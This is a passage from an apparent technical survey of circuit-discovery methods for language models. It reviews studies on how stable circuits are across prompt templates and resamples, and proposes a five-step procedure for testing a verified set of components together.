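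The circuit found for a task can depend on how the prompts are worded. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found circuits for individual subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Averaging scores over all the templates would mix the two groups, which screening each template separately avoids.

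Different lists can still reflect the same mechanism, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but those found for one frequency range also worked for the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. A researcher should therefore test each list on the other's prompts before concluding that a model uses two mechanisms.

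Keeping only connections that recur is a sensible precaution. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports the share of repeated searches that include each connection, which is more informative than a single list. It also found that circuits in image models became more stable with more examples. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of connections in one test and 6.5% in another changed sign across ten samples. Filtering out unstable connections improved one measure of circuit quality in all six of their validation tests but worsened another in four. Their filter is also too lenient because it divides the spread of the resampled averages, which is already the standard error, by the square root of the number of resamples. With ten resamples, this makes the intervals about 3.2 times too narrow.

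### Testing the verified list as a group

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, show how to go from a shortlist of heads to a set of heads tested together. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answers. They shortlisted 192 of its 384 heads by direct contribution to the logits and narrowed these to 48 with single-head interventions. They then built sets of up to 12 heads, at each step adding the head that most improved the set as a whole.

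Removing the final sets of 1 to 12 heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect, compared with 2% to 7% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. On a task with written reports, removing eight heads chosen on symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets. But the first stage ranked only direct effects, so it could have missed heads that act through later heads.

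For a verified list of 50 components, the following tests would take a few hundred runs per prompt pair:

1. Replace all 50 in the clean run and compare the result with the sum of their single effects. A much larger joint effect suggests backups, and a much smaller one suggests components that depend on each other in a chain. Repeat with 100 random sets matched by layer and component type.
2. Restore all 50 in the contrasting run. Then try a stricter version that holds every component outside the list at its contrasting value. This shows whether the list is enough to produce the behaviour.
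3. Repeat the stricter test 50 times, leaving out a different component each time, to find members that add nothing to the group. Testing every pair would take 1,225 runs, so it is better to save pair tests for components near the cutoff.
4. Replace a small group with a common role, screen again, and verify the components whose estimates grew most. Add any backups to the list and repeat the first two tests.
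5. Keep the list fixed and test it on new prompts, new templates and an unrelated task. Asiaee treats such a result as a claim about a stated population of tests, so the researcher should choose that population in advance.

If the claim is about connections, the second test should keep only the selected connections. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
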